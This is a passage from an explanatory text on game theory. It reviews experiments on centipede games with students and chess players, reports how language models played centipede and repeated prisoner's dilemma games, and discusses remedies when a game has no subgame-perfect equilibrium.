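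One explanation is that players are unsure about each other's motives. If a few people pass out of altruism, selfish players also have a reason to pass early on, because their opponent may be an altruist or may pass in the hope of facing one. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, assuming about 5 percent altruists was enough to fit the data well. But altruism cannot explain everything. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, which they wrote with Mark Fey, reports that subjects still frequently missed the equilibrium outcome when passing did not increase the total payoff.

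If people pass because they cannot reason backward, chess players should pass less often. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first turn when they played each other, including all 26 Grandmasters who had the chance. Students reached the equilibrium outcome about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Since facing a chess player does not make students better at reasoning, this suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter a great deal.

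Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, then ran the game with 206 players at two chess tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9 percent of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did. The players did not know who their opponents were, but at a chess tournament they probably assumed they were facing other chess players. That difference seems too small to explain why every Grandmaster stopped at once in the earlier experiment and none did in this one.

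The same players also took part in a "race to 100", which tests backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins ten dollars. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Altruism and beliefs about the opponent hardly matter, because this strategy wins whatever the other player does. Nearly 60 percent of the chess players solved the game, but none of those who solved it perfectly had stopped at the first turn of the centipede game, so at least these players passed even though they could reason backward.

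Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, compared two six-turn centipede games that differ only in what happens if nobody stops. In one, both players get nothing (164 participants), and in the other, they split the money equally (162 participants). Player 2 does better by stopping at turn 6 in either game, so both games have the same SPE. But the prospect of an equal split, though off the equilibrium path, made players about 24 percentage points more likely to reach the end.

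### Language models in the same games

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave these two games to eight large language models. They switched off the models' reasoning mode and measured how likely each was to stop at each turn. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always stopped at most turns, which is close to the SPE. GPT-5.1 always passed in the game with the equal split, while its successor GPT-5.4 always stopped from turn 3 onward.

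Equilibrium play is weak evidence of strategic reasoning here. GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed a comprehension test about the rules, so working backward from turn 6 is probably not why they stopped. We also cannot infer from these results how these models would play with reasoning switched on, or how newer models would play.

In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models played games that included ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. The prompt told them how many rounds there would be, so the only SPE is to defect in every round. Three models show how much their play varied:

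- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10.
- Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still did so 57 percent of the time in round 10.

People typically cooperate between 10 and 20 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern fits the last step of backward induction but not the earlier ones. Defecting only in the last round can be a good strategy against an opponent who would otherwise keep cooperating, even though it is not part of an SPE. Affonso also found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 to 1.5 percent over successive versions. To predict how such agents will play, a designer therefore needs to test the particular models and retest them after an update.

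### What to do when no equilibrium exists

If a game has no SPE, every complete plan gives some player a reason to deviate after some history. So if an agent predicted what everyone would do in every situation, and all players believed the prediction, at least one of them would have a reason to deviate from it. Similarly, if a designer published instructions for all participants, some participant would do better by ignoring them in some situation.

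How much this matters in practice depends on the game. In Osborne's game where a player can take 2 or go on to choose a number below 1, the problem arises only if the player turns down the 2, which no sensible player would do. In the greyhound game, some plans leave a bettor with only a tiny possible gain from deviating. In the game where Alice and Bob pass the move back and forth, every plan leaves someone with a substantial gain from deviating. It is therefore worth checking which player would deviate, after which history and for how much, before looking for a remedy.

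**Accepting a small ε** is the simplest response when the possible gains are smaller than the errors in the payoffs or the cost of looking for a better strategy. But small gains can add up. A bidder who gains a hundredth of a cent per auction makes $100 a day from a million daily auctions. We should also measure the gain at the point when the player can deviate, not at the start of the game, for the reason Mailath and colleagues gave.

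A platform designer can guarantee that an SPE exists by supplying a public signal, if payoffs and choices are continuous. A trading platform, for example, can easily publish a random number at the right time. The signal also adds equilibria, so the designer may have to recommend one of them. Agents with no common platform may have no such signal, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

A modeler can replace a public signal with noise, in the form of an atomless chance move. This is most convincing when the noise already exists, as with weather or demand, and the modeler had left it out for simplicity. Invented noise has the same drawback as an assumed signal. Whether the noise is real or invented, payoffs must still be continuous in the players' actions.

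**Changing the model** works well when the new model is more accurate, as with whole-cent bets. But a change can remove the conflict that made the game interesting. Suppose we replace the payoffs in the passing game with a discounted average, in which each period counts as (−1, 2) if Alice has the move and (−2, 1) if Bob has it. The game now has an SPE in which Alice always keeps the move and Bob always passes it back. But Alice can no longer get 0 by passing the move forever, which was her reason to deviate in the original game. The new equilibrium is useful only if the discounted payoffs describe the real situation better than the original ones.
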